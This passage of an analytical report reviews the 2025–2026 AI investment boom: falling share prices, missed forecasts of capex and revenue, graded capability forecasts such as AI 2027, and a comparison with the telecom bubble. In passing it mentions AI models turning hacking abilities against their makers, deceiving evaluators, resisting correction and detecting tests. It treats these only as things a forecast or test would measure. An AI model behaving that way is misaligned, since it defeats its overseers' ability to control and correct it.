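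Worries about financing and returns are the best-supported explanations for the decline in share prices. In October and November, while shares were falling, investors learned much of the bad news about hyperscalers' cash flow, Google's search revenue and Anthropic's third-quarter loss. The timing makes both explanations plausible but does not show how much of the decline each caused. The two are also hard to separate, because lenders become cautious when they doubt future revenue.

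The midterms are a weaker explanation, because some AI shares, such as SharonAI's, had already dropped steeply in October, before Americans voted on November 3. Investors could have anticipated the result, or expected a new Congress to restrict data centers. An analyst could test this by comparing the share prices of companies that depend on new American sites with those of similar companies building elsewhere, in the hours after the results. Without such a comparison, the election's role is a commentator's untested claim.

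Safety warnings are an even weaker explanation for October's losses. Axios published its account of employees' fears about unreleased models on November 24, after those losses. Investors also bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. Warnings might matter more if they led investors to expect a government halt.

If investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, a fall in share prices has still more possible explanations. Investors might have become less afraid of losing their jobs, or more confident that the government would compensate them. In Chen's model, taxing the winners and paying displaced households lowers AI share prices because people need less protection. An election that made such payments more likely could therefore lower AI share prices without changing anyone's forecast of AI progress.

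## How well past forecasts have done

Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to compare them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated both AI spending and AI companies' revenue. They predicted AI's abilities more accurately, but that is little evidence of how accurate forecasts of catastrophic harm are.

### Capital spending

Stock analysts have underestimated hyperscalers' capital spending three years in a row. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus implied growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but spending grew more than 50% in each year. For 2026, analysts expected growth of 25–30% last winter and now expect around 80%.

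In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, Barton put the consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending at $518 billion in late 2025, up 65% since the start of that year, which implies an initial forecast of about $314 billion. Chalfin and Pugh of the research firm CreditSights forecast $602 billion in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (2025) and raised that figure three months later in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (2026). The five largest hyperscalers spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and as of August analysts expected them to spend another $469 billion in the second half, according to Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026).

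| Date of estimate | Who made it | Capex in 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Consensus | about 314 |
| October 2025 | Consensus | 465 |
| November 2025 | CreditSights | 602 |
| December 2025 | Consensus | 527 |
| February 2026 | CreditSights | 750 |
| August 2026 | Consensus | 799 |

The lists of companies may differ slightly between rows, but not by enough to explain a rise of this size.

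Analysts seem to wait for the companies to announce their plans before updating their forecasts. On January 26, S&P Global (2026) still put the consensus for 2026 spending at almost $500 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta then published their guidance, and LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) put the consensus above $600 billion by February 10. The companies' guidance was much closer to what they now expect to spend. In January, four companies' plans totaled a little over $640 billion, about 12% below their current plans. Fitzgerald notes that their combined guidance fell slightly between July and October.

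Forecasters who knew about the pattern still guessed too low. In December 2025, Goldman's strategists suggested that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion and reach $727 billion. By the following August, the consensus was about $70 billion higher than that.

By August, analysts had raised their 2027 estimates even more, by an average of 183% for the five companies, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. These errors all come from a single boom, so they don't justify adding another 50% to today's consensus. Analysts who follow company guidance will probably overestimate investment in the first year that companies cut back.

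A forecast of AI spending can be correct even if the spending doesn't pay off. In August, shares in the five hyperscalers were down an average of 3.6% for the year, so an investor who predicted the boom exactly but bought those shares at the start of the year would have lost money. Shares in five of their suppliers had gained an average of 100%. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plans.

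### How UBS's forecast aged

In *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (November 2025), the Swiss bank UBS expected worldwide AI capex to grow from $423 billion in 2025 to $571 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. UBS considered this realistic because $1.3 trillion would be only about 1% of world GDP, a smaller share than in earlier infrastructure booms. It now expects capex to pass $1.3 trillion in 2027, three years earlier than it had forecast.

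The later figures come from Bolliger (2026), in *Capex taper tantrum*, from 潘, in *瑞银上调AI资本支出预测*, and from UBS's *Sustaining resilience*.

| Date of UBS forecast | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 423 | 571 | about 700, implied by the path to 2030 |
| July 2026 | not given | 820 | 990 |
| September 2026 | 506 | 998 | 1,447 |
| November 2026 | not given | about 1,000 | 1,400 |

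Most of the error comes from memory chips. In September, UBS estimated that spending on memory would rise from $71 billion in 2025 to $367 billion in 2026, mainly because of higher prices. Spending on everything else would rise 45%, from $435 billion to $631 billion. The original forecast had total spending growing 35%, only about ten percentage points less than UBS's estimate for everything except memory.

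UBS expects spending on memory to be $923 billion in 2027 and other spending to fall to $525 billion. Like TrendForce's estimate, the memory figure is probably too high, because AI companies would have to buy most of the memory sold worldwide.

The bank also raised its figure for 2025 by $83 billion after the year had ended. It either found spending it had missed or began to count more kinds of spending, so part of the gap between its old and new forecasts is not growth.

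Comparisons with other forecasts need similar care because UBS's forecast covers AI spending by all companies, while the consensus covers all spending by a few of them. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about 75% of the five largest hyperscalers' 2026 capex would go to AI. The closest match to UBS's measure is the estimate from Goldman's economists, $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027. UBS's chief economist expects hyperscalers to spend $1.75 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天* (2026). That figure covers all of the cloud companies' capex, so it does not contradict the bank's $1.4 trillion for AI.

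### Revenue

The best record of revenue forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey asked 421 people, most of them early in careers connected with AI, to predict developments in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet the group's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

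Part of the error came from an outdated starting point. The survey put revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct base would have produced only $19.2 billion.

*AI 2027* did better. It projected that the leading AI company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For 2026, it projected revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was above the projected level by October, at $81 billion, but investors had valued the company at only $965 billion in May, well below the projected valuation.

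In a 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, the best available figure was $60 billion, and *How did Leo do* called revenue the essay's clearest miss. If he meant revenue for the whole industry, that judgment was premature. Anthropic's annual revenue rate in October plus OpenAI's at the end of 2025 already exceeds $100 billion, so revenue reached the predicted level at most a few months late.

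Broader revenue forecasts are harder to check. UBS predicted that AI spending outside China would reach about $500 billion in 2026 and that AI-related revenue, "both direct and indirect", would reach the same amount, WealthBriefingAsia reported. The spending forecast was far too low. No company publishes its indirect AI revenue, so the revenue forecast could be right or wrong depending on how much advertising and ordinary cloud computing is counted as AI revenue.

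A later UBS estimate, in *Can AI power the market even higher?* (2025), put potential AI revenue at $1.5 trillion a year but did not say when it would arrive, so no year's results can refute it. UBS assumed that labor accounts for half of a $117 trillion world economy, that AI can automate a third of tasks, and that vendors capture 10% of the value. Those rounded inputs multiply to nearly $2 trillion, not $1.5 trillion.

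Doubters have made fewer predictions that anyone can check. Cahn, Bain and JPMorgan calculated how much revenue the investment would need, not how much it would get. The shortfall Bain forecast is for 2030, so it can't be checked yet. One recent prediction did come true: in July, Bolliger expected hyperscalers' capex to overtake their operating cash flow as early as the third quarter, and in that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Bolliger still advised clients to stay invested in AI.

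Revenue has therefore supported the optimists more than the doubters so far. But the three AI developers in the survey added only about $24 billion of annualized revenue in 2025, while hyperscalers spent $416 billion on capex, by Vanguard's count.

### Capability and timelines

The 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey predicted test scores much better than revenue. The table gives the best AI results by the end of 2025.

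| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

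People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted a year of AI test results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so the results could not show which group was more likely to be right. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting when AI will transform the economy.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by estimating how fast each measured quantity had moved compared with the scenario. They concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised this to about 75% in July with more data (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

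The grade depends on the weight given to each prediction. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors averaged whole categories so that computing would not dominate, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In one category, the original forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues also included an incorrect curve for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of programming task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but 104% of the pace predicted by the curve their model had actually produced.

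Outside checks broadly agree. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September. The creator of *AI 2027 Tracker*, who has no connection with the scenario's authors, uses AI agents to collect evidence on each prediction and personally approves every change of status. The creator concluded that the scenario may have the dates wrong but describes the underlying forces well. Aschenbrenner's essay has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its major predictions on track, four still undecided, and one, that open models would fall far behind, clearly wrong.

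In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would have one when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update used METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

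That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate from one company's data. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed between 1.3 and 3 times normal. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 times normal. The low end would put progress well behind what the November update claims. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group had also recently begun to use AI companies' revenue as an input to its timelines. Strong revenue and short timelines are therefore no longer fully independent evidence in its forecasts.

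Wider comparisons suggest that most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, which gives the assessment some credibility. However, Todd argued early that AI might advance quickly, and so has a reason to stress how quickly it has.

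The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same groups for longer-range predictions since the summer of 2025, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the round described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast AI's overall effect on society, the arrival of general AI, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon forecasts can be checked soon, but the other two may take decades to settle, so for now the panel's answers are mostly informed opinion whose accuracy can't yet be judged.

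State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, and a forecaster who attaches no probabilities can raise the rate by choosing easier predictions.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% if the risk is 1% and 99.0% if it is 0.1%, so ten such years should raise that person's probability for the lower risk only from 50% to 52%. Forecasts of a higher risk are easier to test. If the alternatives were 10% and 0.1%, the same ten years would raise the probability of the lower risk to 74%.

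The years so far without a catastrophe are an even weaker guide if the danger grows with AI's abilities, because they involved less capable systems. A correct forecast of extinction could never be confirmed, because nobody would survive to check it.

Forecasters can instead be scored on earlier steps toward harm. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas during 2025. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, so that question had no result. The ratings rose in the other three:

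| Area | Median probability of a higher rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |
| Acting autonomously | 65% | 0.12 |

The squared error, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average here is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The respondents' largest error was to underestimate how soon OpenAI would consider its models a serious aid to weapon-making, even though three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but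 only about 0.6% did.

Company ratings are an imperfect measure, since the company decides when to raise them and can remove a category, as OpenAI did. It is therefore useful to check dated warnings about specific abilities as well. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 the training that made a model good at programming would also make it a good hacker. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario, points to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. The model found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The prediction was right about the ability but a few months early. This does not show that the scenario is right about loss of control, which would require a model to use such abilities against its makers' wishes and succeed.

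### The telecom boom

Investors often compare AI with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, in which companies built far more network capacity than customers needed. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T Labs, found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. A company that used the faster figure to build for demand two years ahead would have ended up with almost 40 times the capacity it needed.

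Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and their shareholders lost nearly everything. WorldCom had also falsified its accounts. Internet companies later used the cables cheaply. John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Dow Jones, calls this kind of episode a "useful bubble".

AI demand is better documented than internet traffic was. Cloud companies publish their sales every quarter, so forecasters don't have to rely on rumors about how much customers pay. Bolliger also cites OpenRouter figures that show weekly token use growing about eightfold in the first half of 2026, though token counts can overstate revenue growth.

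Asset life is a larger difference. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went to data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. A surplus of short-lived equipment disappears sooner. If an industry has 20% more capacity than customers want, stops buying, and has equipment evenly spread in age, the surplus is gone in ten months if the equipment lasts five years, but takes more than four years to clear if it lasts 25.

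Many telecom builders also had large debts and little other income, while hyperscalers have profitable older businesses. Bolliger points out that semiconductor shares cost about 26 times expected earnings, compared with roughly 150 times at the peak of the dot-com boom. That comparison is less reassuring because chipmakers' earnings come largely from AI spending and would fall if that spending fell.

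Hyperscalers have also become less flexible. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these equal more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, though some will pay for energy and inventory. Smaller builders that borrow against contracts with a few AI customers resemble the telecom companies much more closely than hyperscalers do.

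### What would count against each position

UBS says it would worry about a turning point if capacity grew faster than demand, AI developers' revenue slowed sharply, or cloud customers used less of the available capacity. Webindia123's *AI investment to rise to USD 1.4 trillion in 2027* (2026) lists these signs alongside the bank's forecast. The table adds comparable tests for the other positions. The revenue threshold in the second row is the extra yearly revenue needed for a 10% return on 2026 capex if half of revenue remains after running costs.

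| Main claim | Observation that would count against it | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will repay the spending | Cloud growth slows and rents for older chips fall while companies are still adding capacity; AWS grows less than 40% in 2027 | Quarterly results during 2027; full-year results in early 2028 |
| Revenue will fall short | AI revenue, counted once, rises by more than about $330 billion in a year without a fall in margins | Early 2028, for 2027 |
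| AI will be powerful soon | Leading companies still depend on human researchers, and AI speeds up their progress no more than it does now | End of 2027 |
| Powerful AI will be dangerous | Outside evaluators find less deception and less resistance to correction as models become more capable, in tests the models cannot recognize | With each major model, though no single result would settle it |
| AI will change the economy only over decades | US productivity grows more than 5% a year for two years, and firms in most industries hand large amounts of work to agents | Around 2029 at the earliest |
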